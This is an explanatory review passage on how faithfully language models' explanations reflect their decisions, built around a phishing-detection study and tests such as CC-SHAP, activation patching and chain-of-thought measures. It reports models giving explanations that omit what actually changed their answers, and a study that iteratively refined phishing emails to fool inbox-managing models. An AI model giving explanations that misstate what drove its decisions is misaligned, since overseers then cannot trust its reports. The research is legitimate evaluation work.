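Earlier studies had used different models and data, so their results were hard to compare. Parcalabescu and Frank built the Comparative Consistency Bank to run the tests under the same conditions. It covers 11 open models: base and chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion), plus the much older GPT-2. The five tasks, with 100 items each, are judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), spotting which of two statements defies common sense (ComVE), and three reasoning tasks.

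The table gives the e-SNLI results for three of the models. Percentages are the share of items that each test counted as faithful.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Biasing hints | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Reasoning cut short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Mistake added to reasoning | 58% | 18% | 0% |
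| Reasoning paraphrased | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before answer | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Between 1% and 65% of the explanations from the base version of Llama 2 7B count as faithful, depending on the test. The base version does better than the chat version on four tests, but worse on the other two and on both variants of CC-SHAP.

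GPT-2, for example, hardly reacts to edits, so it scores 100% on tests in which a faithful model should keep its answer and 0% on tests in which the answer should change.

CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits, but even then the correlation across individual items ranged from −0.23 to 0.42, depending on the model and task. With 100 items, a correlation within about 0.2 of zero could easily be chance. CC-SHAP varied less than the other tests when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated them. The models worded their explanations differently each time, which changed the other tests' results, but the input contributions stayed nearly the same.

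Larger models solved the tasks better, but their self-consistency did not consistently rise or fall with size. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that they could neither detect nor rule out a relationship between the two. The effect of size would have been hard to isolate anyway, because all the 13-billion-parameter models are versions of Llama 2 and all the 40-billion-parameter models are versions of Falcon.

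### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including CC-SHAP, measures faithfulness. CC-SHAP compares how inputs affect outputs, and the other tests compare the outputs themselves, but none of them examines the process that produced the answer. A model could use one internal mechanism to answer and another to explain without ever contradicting itself. They therefore say the tests measure self-consistency, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

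They add that passing a test is always provisional, because the tester may not have tried the edit that would expose an inconsistency. They compare the tester to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours without catching a contradiction. Looking inside the model would be more like using a lie detector, though they admit that nobody knows how similar the two internal processes would have to be for an explanation to count as faithful.

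The argument matters less to an analyst who only wants to know which edits to an email would have changed the verdict, since that question is about the detector's behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in these practical terms. Its test edits the prompt and, when the edit changes the decision, checks whether the explanation mentions the edit. A developer who wants to repair the detector needs to know more about how it reached the verdict.

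The tests themselves can also fail to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited facts in language models so that the reasons for the models' answers were known. One version might be edited to give Berlin as the capital of France, and another to give London. Both should answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful for one version is unfaithful for the other. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

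No test beat guessing on all four tasks with both models. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP chose correctly between 35% and 90% of the time. Both extremes come from a task on which the changes to the models' knowledge often seem to have failed, so they are weak evidence of how well CC-SHAP works. On the fact-checking task, where the changes worked best, it chose correctly 55% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, barely better than guessing.

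The counterfactual-edit test never identified the right explanation on any task, partly because a pass/fail test often gives both explanations the same result, which counts as a miss. When Zaman and Srivastava instead measured the change in the answer's probability, the score of the test that replaces the reasoning with dots rose from 1% to 82% for one model on fact-checking.

### Tests that look inside the model

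A direct response to the self-consistency argument is to examine the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) keep CC-SHAP's comparison but replace Shapley values with activation patching. They run the model on the original input and on a version with a few words swapped so that the answer should change. They then copy one hidden state at a time from the original run into the altered one and measure how much this restores the original output. They do this for both the answer and the explanation, which gives a map of the important tokens and layers for each. The score is the cosine similarity between the two maps.

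Patching avoids the incomplete texts that SHAP needs, and Yeo and colleagues found that it ranked the swapped words above the others far more reliably than SHAP did. However, the comparison is biased towards patching, because its two runs differ only in the swapped words.

CC-SHAP and the patching measure can disagree widely. On ComVE, the base version of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on the patching measure. CC-SHAP scores also differ greatly between studies. Yeo and colleagues report 0.47 to 0.98 on ComVE, whereas the scores in the Comparative Consistency Bank for explanations written after the answer range from −0.09 to 0.12. The studies used different models and prompts, so CC-SHAP scores from different papers can't be compared.

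Even a perfect match between the maps would show only that the model used the same parts of the network, not that the explanation is true. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, therefore test the content of the explanation in three steps:

1. Another language model extracts the concepts that the explanation cites as reasons.
2. An interpretability method checks whether each concept is present in the model's hidden states or affects its answer.
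3. The score is the share of the cited concepts that pass this check.

$$F(x,e) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}\bigl[I(c_i) > 0\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $e$ is the explanation, $p$ is the number of concepts it cites, and $I(c_i)$ is the importance of concept $c_i$ inside the model.

The check depends on the task. To name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model should first identify Ingmar Bergman. If the explanation mentions Bergman, NeuroFaith translates hidden states from the early part of the computation into words and looks for his name. For classification, it represents each concept as the difference between the average hidden state of texts that contain it and that of texts that don't. It gradually subtracts this difference while the model classifies a text and measures the effect on the probability of the chosen class. (The formula as printed counts a concept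 if the probability rises as the concept is removed. The intended sign is presumably the opposite.)

For a phishing email, an explanation that cites the link and the urgent wording would score 0.5 if only the link affected the verdict. But an explanation that cites only the link would score 1 even if the sender's address mattered more, because NeuroFaith doesn't penalize omissions. An explanation that omitted Eftekharizadeh's expert could score 1 for the same reason.

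The version that looks for Bergman has a further weakness, since a model may represent a concept without using it. The translation may also miss concepts that the model does represent. When the models answered correctly, the translation found the right intermediate name only 48% to 65% of the time, either because it missed the name or because the models had taken a shortcut to the answer.

Bhan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognize unfaithful explanations from the language model's hidden states. When they adjusted those states in the direction the classifier had learned, about 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations became faithful by NeuroFaith's own measure.

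Eftekharizadeh shows that evidence from a model's internals can easily mislead. In Llama 3.2 3B, a direction in the hidden states encoded almost perfectly which option the expert had named. Editing the model along that direction shifted the start of its explanation more than editing along a random direction did, which would normally count as good evidence that the explanation used the expert's opinion. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the fitting procedure with the option labels scrambled, the resulting direction produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the apparent evidence was unrelated to what the expert said.

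None of the three main models passed this stricter comparison. A fourth passed on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a causal link between the expert's opinion and the explanation is "not established", though one may still exist.

Training may link a model's explanations to its answers. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to state how removing a hint would change its answer, while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. The model's answers still changed slightly during training. Where they did, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though the training examples described the old behaviour. Patches that shifted its answers also shifted its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the constraint on behaviour.

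Patching any important position might disturb both outputs, so this result would also need a control like Eftekharizadeh's. The lower correlation in the other model suggests, however, that general disturbance is not the only cause. An off-the-shelf language model prompted to classify emails may not have had any training of this kind.

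## What did the phishing study that reported the trade-off find?

Kuikel and colleagues tested how accurately language models classify phishing emails and whether the models' explanations align with their verdicts. Most of their accuracy figures come from models they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled emails, but the alignment scores come from the models before that training. The reported trade-off is based only on the alignment experiment, which covered three models and 40 emails.

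### Emails, models and training

The legitimate emails came from the Enron collection, which contains about 500,000 messages from 158 employees. The phishing emails came from the Nazario collection, and the researchers kept only those from 2015 to 2024 to capture newer tactics. They used 2,500 emails from each source and gave the models the sender, subject and body.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads text but isn't built to write it. Llama 7B and Llama 8B are the base versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which continue a text but have had no special training in following instructions. Wizard 7B is a version of another open model, Mistral, with that training. Kuikel and colleagues fine-tuned all four in three ways:

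- Binary classification shows the model labelled emails and penalizes it for giving the correct label a low probability.
- Contrastive learning uses sets of three emails, two of the same class and one of the other. It pulls the model's internal representations of the matching pair together and pushes the third away.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make a preferred response more probable than a rejected one.

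The study reports accuracy only for binary classification. On validation emails, BERT reached 98.6%, Llama 8B 93.3%, Llama 7B 90.9% and Wizard 83.7%. For the other two methods, it reports the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and concludes from DPO's higher losses that it worked much worse. That comparison is weak because losses from different methods are on different scales. But the standard DPO loss is about 0.69 before training, so Wizard's DPO loss of 11.58 on the validation emails suggests that something went wrong.

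### The explanation test

For the second experiment, the researchers took 20 phishing emails from Nazario and 20 legitimate ones from Enron. Each model classified the emails and explained its answers. The researchers calculated CC-SHAP, which compares how the words of the email contributed to the verdict with how they contributed to the explanation.

| Model | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged | CC-SHAP on phishing | CC-SHAP on legitimate emails |
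|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0 of 20 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Llama 8B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 of 20 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Wizard 7B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.123 | 0.192 |

One of the phishing emails impersonates Chase Bank. Its subject line announces an urgent security survey, and the sender's address ends in "co.gov" and misspells "security". Llama 7B classified the email as legitimate. Its explanation was that the sender's name matched the company in the subject line and that the link led to a secure website. Its CC-SHAP score was 0.991, the highest of the three models. Llama 8B and Wizard both classified the email as phishing. Their similar explanations cited an address that doesn't belong to Chase and the message's sense of urgency. Llama 8B scored 0.900 and Wizard scored 0.285.

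So the model that was wrong had the best score, and two explanations that an analyst would find nearly interchangeable had very different scores. CC-SHAP doesn't measure whether a verdict is right or what an explanation claims, so neither result is a fault in the metric. But even a high score is little evidence that a model relied on the reasons it stated. The influential words that the study lists are "bank", "card", "protect", "quality" and "security" for the Llamas, and "participate", "subscribe" and "update" for Wizard. None of them comes from the domain of the sender's address, which both correct explanations cited. A score of 0.900 doesn't show that the domain mattered, though it may have, since the listed words are only examples.

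### Three models and 40 emails

With only 20 phishing emails, the recall figures are rough. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, are:

| Phishing emails caught | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |

The test doesn't establish which Llama is the better detector. Wizard's lead is probably real, at least for emails like these. If two detectors had the same recall and were tested on separate sets of 20 phishing emails, a gap as wide as 16 caught to 8 would occur only about 2% of the time. All three models were tested on the same emails, so an exact calculation would depend on which ones each model caught. The false positive rates are much less certain. A detector that wrongly flags none of 20 legitimate emails could still have a false positive rate of 16%, which would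 make it unusable in most mailboxes.

The gap in CC-SHAP scores is far too wide to be explained by the number of emails, but the study compared only three models. If detection performance and self-consistency were unrelated, the best of three detectors would still have the lowest consistency score one time in three. The two Llama models are also closely related, so the comparison is closer to one between two models, where the chance is one in two. Of the two Llamas, the one that caught more phishing had the higher CC-SHAP score, though both differences are small.

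The experiment can't separate the effect of being a better detector from the effect of being a different kind of model, because Wizard differs from the Llamas in more than recall. It belongs to another model family and was trained to follow instructions. That training isn't an obvious reason for its low score, since Parcalabescu and Frank found that instruction-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions.

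The Llamas also called most of the 40 emails legitimate (32 for Llama 7B and 34 for Llama 8B). Llama 8B was 65% accurate, while labelling every email legitimate would have been 50% accurate. The content of the email may have had little effect on these models' verdicts and equally little on their explanations. CC-SHAP wouldn't reveal this, because it divides each word's contribution by the total. If the whole email shifts the probability of "legitimate" by one percentage point, the words' shares of that shift count as much as their shares of a large one. The contributions before this division would show whether the Llamas consistently used the email or consistently ignored it.

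### Before and after fine-tuning

Kuikel and colleagues mention in passing that the explanation test used "the baseline models", and the error counts support this. The fine-tuned Llama 8B was 93.3% accurate on emails from the same two sources, so it should have misclassified about 3 of the 40 emails in the explanation test, but the Llama 8B used there misclassified 14. Llama 7B misclassified 12, compared with an expected 4 or so.

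Fine-tuning reversed the accuracy ranking. Wizard was the most accurate of the three language models in the explanation test but the least accurate after fine-tuning. The study gives CC-SHAP scores only for the models before fine-tuning, so comparing those scores with the fine-tuned accuracies would lead to the equally unfounded conclusion that more accurate models are more consistent. The study also gives no CC-SHAP score for BERT, the most accurate detector of all. BERT doesn't write explanations, so it would have needed a post-hoc method and a different test.

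Like Wizard's fall, the results in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) show that a model's rank before fine-tuning is a poor guide to its rank afterwards. The paper tested three open models on a mixture of spam, phishing and legitimate emails before and after fine-tuning. Google's Gemma 2 9B went from the least accurate (51%) to the most accurate (91%), while a Mistral model improved from 71% to 84% and Llama 3.1 8B only from 61% to 68%. Fine-tuning might also change a model's self-consistency. Measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning would test the trade-off better than comparing Wizard with the Llamas, because it would keep the model's family and size constant.

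### Why are the Llama scores so high?

Parcalabescu and Frank had already applied CC-SHAP to the same base version of Llama 2 7B. On three other tasks, the explanations it gave after answering scored −0.11, −0.05 and −0.04, compared with 0.97 in the phishing study. None of their 11 models scored above 0.25 on those tasks. The instruction-trained Mistral, which is related to Wizard, scored between 0.11 and 0.18. Wizard's 0.12 is ordinary by that standard, but the Llamas' high scores need explaining.

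The task may be responsible, since an email is longer than the sentence pairs in some of the original tasks, and a base model may respond differently to a request to classify it. The prompt may matter too, because the measured contributions depend on the surrounding instructions to give a verdict and an explanation.

The calculation also differs, at least as the papers describe it. Kuikel and colleagues hide words by replacing them with a padding token, a filler normally used only to make inputs the same length, and long runs of padding may themselves affect the model's output. Their published formulas also leave out the step of averaging each word's shares over the tokens of the explanation.

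None of this proves a mistake, because Yeo and colleagues reported CC-SHAP scores of up to 0.98 with other models and prompts. Someone could run Kuikel and colleagues' published code with Llama 2 7B on one of the original tasks. A score near the one first reported for that task would suggest that the emails or the prompt caused the difference, and a score near 0.97 would suggest that the calculation did.

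"Faithfulness" in the study's title would be too strong a word even if the scores were reliable. CC-SHAP measures only self-consistency, so the study could show at most that Wizard used the email differently when explaining its verdicts than when reaching them.

### Two collections from different decades

The Enron emails date from the early 2000s, and Bobe and colleagues describe them as formal and full of professional jargon. Most of the phishing emails are more than a decade newer. A detector trained on the two collections could therefore do well by recognizing old office correspondence, without learning much about phishing.

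Public email collections are easy to tell apart. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) combined four of them, including Nazario and a version of Enron, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy. BERT's 98.6% in the phishing study is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to recognize phishing. In the same paper, a fine-tuned BERT caught 99.6% of phishing and spam with a false positive rate of 0.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger and newer model that had not been trained on those collections, caught 93.8% with a false positive rate of 4.0%.

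Results on old mail can also be a poor guide to how a detector will perform on new mail. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several trained detectors so that they flagged 1% of the legitimate emails in older public collections. On a collection from 2025, the same detectors flagged 20% to 23%. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the expected 100. The thresholds were the main problem, because the detectors still separated phishing from legitimate mail well when the researchers chose thresholds on the new collection.

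The study hadn't fine-tuned the models in the explanation test, so they can't have learned to tell the two collections apart that way. But it measured their recall on only one pairing of old office mail with newer phishing.

### How newer language models detect phishing

Even Llama 8B's 30% recall depends on how the researchers used the model. *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) put a few example emails in the prompt of a Llama 3 8B model and measured an F1 score of 0.960 on Nazario. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged emails that really are phishing), so a score of 0.960 requires a recall of at least 92%.

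Prompts have a similar effect on more recent models. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. All the emails were synthetic, but the phishing emails contained real malicious links. Six prompts gave the model a general attitude, such as putting security or efficiency first. Others instructed it to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. The table compares the average result for the six general prompts with the best result from the more specific ones.

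| Model | Recall, general prompts | False positive rate, general prompts | Recall, best specific prompt | False positive rate, best specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% | 90.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% | 96.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 15.1% | 93.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest recall of all 11 models with the general prompts, but with a specific prompt it caught more phishing than GPT-5.2. Anyone claiming that the best detector gives the least faithful explanations would therefore have to specify the prompt as well as the model.

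The specific prompts work partly because sender and link domains match in 98.4% of Litvak's legitimate emails. When Litvak tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 legitimate emails whose sender and link domains didn't match, it blocked 72. Its recall fell to 30.1% on phishing emails whose senders had registered a domain to match the link.

Emails from the older collections no longer challenge the strongest models. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, manage an inbox. All six avoided every phishing email from public collections: they reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. The researchers then used each model's responses to refine instructions for writing phishing emails against it. GPT-5.4 and three others missed many of the resulting emails, while the performance of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained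 comparatively stable.

False alarms are still common in some tests. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was 95% accurate on a balanced set of 2,000 emails. On a set of 200 emails, a tenth of them phishing, GPT-4o with a simple prompt caught every phishing email, but about a quarter of the emails it flagged were legitimate.

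Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, gave four models only a summary of each email, with details such as the sender, the subject and whether there was a link. Recall ranged from 92% to 98% and precision from 65% to 71%. The most accurate model, Jev 1.13, returns a label and a confidence value but no explanation. It wrongly flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails as phishing.

None of these studies repeated the CC-SHAP test. Malik and colleagues, who cite the phishing study, asked their three language models for a short reason with every verdict but didn't evaluate the reasons. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* checked whether models correctly named the brand that a phishing website was imitating. This check shows whether part of an explanation is correct, but not whether the brand influenced the verdict.

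Litvak came closer to testing faithfulness by reading the longer responses in which models had let through phishing emails with matching domains. In 98% of those responses, the match appeared in the reasoning as a sign of legitimacy. This fits the prompt's instructions, so the stated reason may well have been the real one, but Litvak did not test that by changing the domains and checking whether the verdict and the reasoning changed together.

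Tests of newer models' explanations have used subjects other than phishing. Mayne and colleagues included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 in their prediction test, which used questions about health, business and ethics. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) applied CC-SHAP to compressed versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. Repeating the phishing test on the leading commercial models would be difficult because CC-SHAP requires the probabilities of the output tokens, which, as Parcalabescu and Frank point out, the companies often don't provide.

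## Do other comparisons show that more accurate models explain themselves less faithfully?

Other comparisons mostly don't show this. Some find the same pattern as the phishing study, but often a second test of the same models gives the opposite result. The closest precedent, from 2023, concerned the reasoning that language models write before they answer. On its measure, a model scored as less faithful if it could solve the problem without writing anything down.

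### Attributions for hate speech

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and annotators highlighted the words that justified a "hateful" or "offensive" label. The researchers then trained six classifiers on the labels: two versions of BERT and four smaller recurrent networks, which process a post word by word. For one BERT and one recurrent network, training also pushed the attention weights, which set how much each word counts as the network processes the post, towards the highlighted words.

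To test faithfulness, the researchers took the five words that LIME ranked highest in each post and calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on highlights | 69.8% | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT | 69.0% | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Recurrent with attention, trained on highlights | 62.9% | 0.343 | −0.075 |
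| Recurrent with convolution | 62.7% | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| Recurrent with attention | 62.1% | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent, plain | 59.5% | 0.421 | −0.051 |

The two most accurate classifiers have the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency. Across all six, accuracy correlates at +0.66 with comprehensiveness, where higher scores mean more faithful explanations, and at +0.85 with sufficiency, where lower scores do.

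Differences in confidence could produce this pattern without any difference in faithfulness. Higher confidence raises comprehensiveness, as in the earlier email example. It also leaves a classifier little room to become more confident when given only its top words. The recurrent networks did become more confident, which is why their sufficiency scores are negative.

Comparing the two BERTs avoids some of these problems because they share an architecture. Training BERT on the highlights raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and improved both of LIME's scores. With attention weights as the explanation instead, the same training lowered comprehensiveness from 0.447 to 0.424 and worsened sufficiency from 0.057 to 0.160, the worst sufficiency score in the study. So whether the extra accuracy came with less faithful explanations depends on the explanation method.

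Mathew and colleagues conclude that models that classify very well don't always give good explanations, but they base this partly on plausibility, which is how well the explanations match the words people highlighted. With LIME explanations, both BERT models scored lowest on a measure of how often an explanation overlaps substantially with the human highlights, but highest on a word-by-word comparison with the same highlights.

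### Attributions on 32 datasets

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) made a much wider comparison in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. On each of 32 datasets, they trained a logistic regression model, which is linear, and random forest and XGBoost models, which both combine many decision trees. They explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, a form of occlusion that replaces one feature at a time with its average value. For each dataset, they selected up to five items per class that all three models had classified correctly, and up to five that all three had got wrong.

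In one comparison that grouped results into five-point bands of the models' F1 scores, F1 was only weakly related to explanation quality. The researchers suggest that the complexity of the dataset matters more.

Their averages for correctly classified items contain two stronger trends, in opposite directions. One faithfulness test correlates the attributions with the effects of changing the features. On this test SHAP's average fell from 0.57 in the lowest band (F1 of 50% to 55%) to 0.28 in the highest (95% to 100%), which looks like the trade-off. The other test, selectivity, is a deletion test in which lower scores are better. There SHAP improved from 0.63 to 0.29 between the same bands. (The paper interprets the low selectivity in the top band as a smaller change in the model's output, which contradicts its own definition of the measure.)

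LIME had no clear trend on the first test. Feature ablation scored above 0.8 in every band, but a high score is nearly guaranteed because the test works in almost exactly the same way as the method.

The bands are also a poor way to isolate the effect of accuracy, because they contain different datasets. A model may reach an F1 of 97% because its task is easy. SHAP used 200 altered copies of each item whether a dataset had four features or 1,776, so its estimates were probably rougher on datasets with more features. Comparing the three models within each dataset would be more informative, since the task and the number of features would stay the same.

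### Stability and model size

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, compared six models on sentiment and news classification. Two of them, BERT and the similar RoBERTa, are small. The other four, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, are much larger and generate text. The researchers used occlusion to find the word that mattered most to each prediction. They then altered the text by adding typos, by deleting, replacing or reordering words, or by translating it into German and back, and counted how often the top word changed.

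| Model | Parameters | Top word changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% |

Unstable predictions don't explain the gap. BERT kept the same label in 99.2% of cases and RoBERTa in all of them, more often than any of the larger models. In the cases where the label stayed the same, BERT's top word still changed 47.1% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the largest Llama.

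The study compares models by size and doesn't report how accurately they classified the texts. It also measures the stability of explanations rather than their faithfulness, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can be "stable yet stably misleading". Their method may also make the larger models look more stable than they are, because it picks the leftmost word when several tie for the greatest importance. If a very confident model's score stays the same whichever word is removed, every word ties and the method always picks the first.

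### Accuracy and CC-SHAP across 11 models

Parcalabescu and Frank published accuracy and CC-SHAP scores for the 11 language models they tested. On e-SNLI, the correlation between the two scores is +0.46 for explanations written after the answer. More accurate models therefore tended to be more self-consistent, the opposite of what Kuikel and colleagues reported for phishing. The correlation is also positive on ComVE (+0.26) and on a task about ambiguous pronouns (+0.29). For reasoning written before the answer, it is +0.22 on e-SNLI.

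Eleven models are too few to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the +0.46 correlation runs from about −0.20 to +0.83, and it should be wider because ten of the models are base and chat versions of the same five. The models also did poorly on e-SNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 21% to 54%, and five did worse than the 33% expected from guessing.

### Seventy-five models and the problem of long explanations

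Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 language models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question, then recorded whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changes the answer than when it doesn't.

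One question described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text didn't settle the matter. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability to the man being outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That reasoning applied equally to the original wording, and the explanation didn't mention "greyish".

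A model could get a perfect score on the counterfactual-edit test described earlier by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Correlating mentions with changed answers removes that loophole, but then the length of the explanations affects the score in another way:

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - f)}{\sqrt{(kh + f)\,\bigl(k(1-h) + 1 - f\bigr)}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, $f$ is the share of other inserted words that they mention, and $k$ is the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of other insertions.

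On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the largest Qwen model's answer, so $k$ is about 0.014. Suppose its short explanations mention 40% of the inserted words that change the answer and 5% of those that don't, while its long ones mention 80% and 40%. The long explanations separate the two kinds of word slightly better, with a gap of 40 percentage points instead of 35. Yet their correlation is 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the short ones, because nearly all the inserted words leave the answer unchanged, and mentioning those words greatly lowers the correlation.

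Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths, plot $h$ against $f$, and measure the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the mentions give no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. The two points in the example would give 0.76.

Faithfulness rose with accuracy on every measure in the study, and the relationship was strongest on this last measure. Larger models also scored higher on it than smaller ones in the same family. The study covers far more models than any other comparison of faithfulness and accuracy, and its results contradict the idea that more accurate models explain themselves less faithfully, at least on these tasks.

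The main reason for caution is that the tasks test common sense and simple inference, where the reason that convinces a person is usually also the one that leads to the right answer. As the researchers acknowledge, a capable model trained to write convincing explanations could score well without reporting anything about its own decision process. In phishing detection, the convincing reason is less likely to be the real one, because a detector can be accurate by relying on quirks of its training emails that no analyst would think to mention. The test also checks for the inserted word itself, so it misses synonyms and gives credit to an explanation that mentions the word only to dismiss it.

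### Right and wrong answers from the same model

Bhan and colleagues compared explanations of correct and incorrect answers instead of comparing good and bad models. Their measure, NeuroFaith, checks the concepts an explanation cites against the model's internal states. The table gives the average faithfulness for correct answers, then for incorrect ones.

| Model | Two-step questions | News articles | Legal clauses |
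|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4%, 57.6% | 54.6%, 65.1% | 58.9%, 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8%, 55.0% | 96.0%, 92.3% | 56.0%, 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8%, 60.2% | 74.0%, 72.4% | 53.0%, 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1%, 32.6% | 86.6%, 84.1% | 94.8%, 84.4% |

Correct answers had more faithful explanations than incorrect ones in nine of the 12 comparisons. The three exceptions all come from the two smaller Gemma models. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as the 1.6 points for the largest Gemma on news articles.

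A plausible reason for the pattern on the two-step questions is that a model that internally identifies a film's director can more easily both name the director's home country and mention the director when it explains its answer. But the models answered only 7% to 22% of these questions correctly, so the averages for correct answers come from a small part of the data.

### Reasoning written before the answer

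The best-known evidence that more capable models explain themselves less faithfully comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had models answer multiple-choice questions with and without writing out their reasoning first. If the answer stayed the same, they took this as a sign that the model hadn't needed the reasoning and had written it to fit an answer it would have given anyway. In one family of proprietary models, faithfulness on this measure rose with size up to 13 billion parameters, then fell as size increased to 175 billion, the largest in the family. The researchers concluded that a model has to be capable enough for a task, but not too capable, to give faithful reasoning.

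Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models. In Llama 2, the larger models again looked less faithful. In the Pythia family, the smallest models also looked unfaithful, but this was because they tended to choose the same letter whatever the question, so their answers stayed the same with or without reasoning.

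To correct for this, the researchers also shuffled the answer options and measured how often a model chose the same letter as before:

$$U_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

$U$ is the share of questions on which the answer stays the same with and without reasoning, and $N$ is the share on which the model picks the same letter after the shuffle. The correction removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the weak models. The remaining unfaithfulness closely followed accuracy, which accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score but only 2.5% in the original score.

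This made Bentham and colleagues distrust the measure, because they saw no reason why higher accuracy should automatically make reasoning less faithful. They suggest that a stronger model may have learned the reasoning steps during training and can use them without writing them out.

The correction also creates part of the relationship. For example, two models could both keep 80% of their answers when they write out their reasoning. One tends to pick particular letters and repeats its choice on 80% of the shuffled questions, so its corrected score is 1.0. The other chooses by content. With four options, its preferred answer lands on the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 3.2. The model that chooses by content therefore looks more than three times as unfaithful, although both rely on their reasoning to the same extent.

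Even without the correction, the measure tests only whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. Siegel and colleagues distinguish this from whether the reasoning accurately describes what drove the answer. A detector might recognize a crude phishing email immediately and reach the same verdict whether or not it wrote anything. If it then correctly wrote that it had relied on the link and the sender's address, the 2023 measure would still count that explanation as unfaithful.

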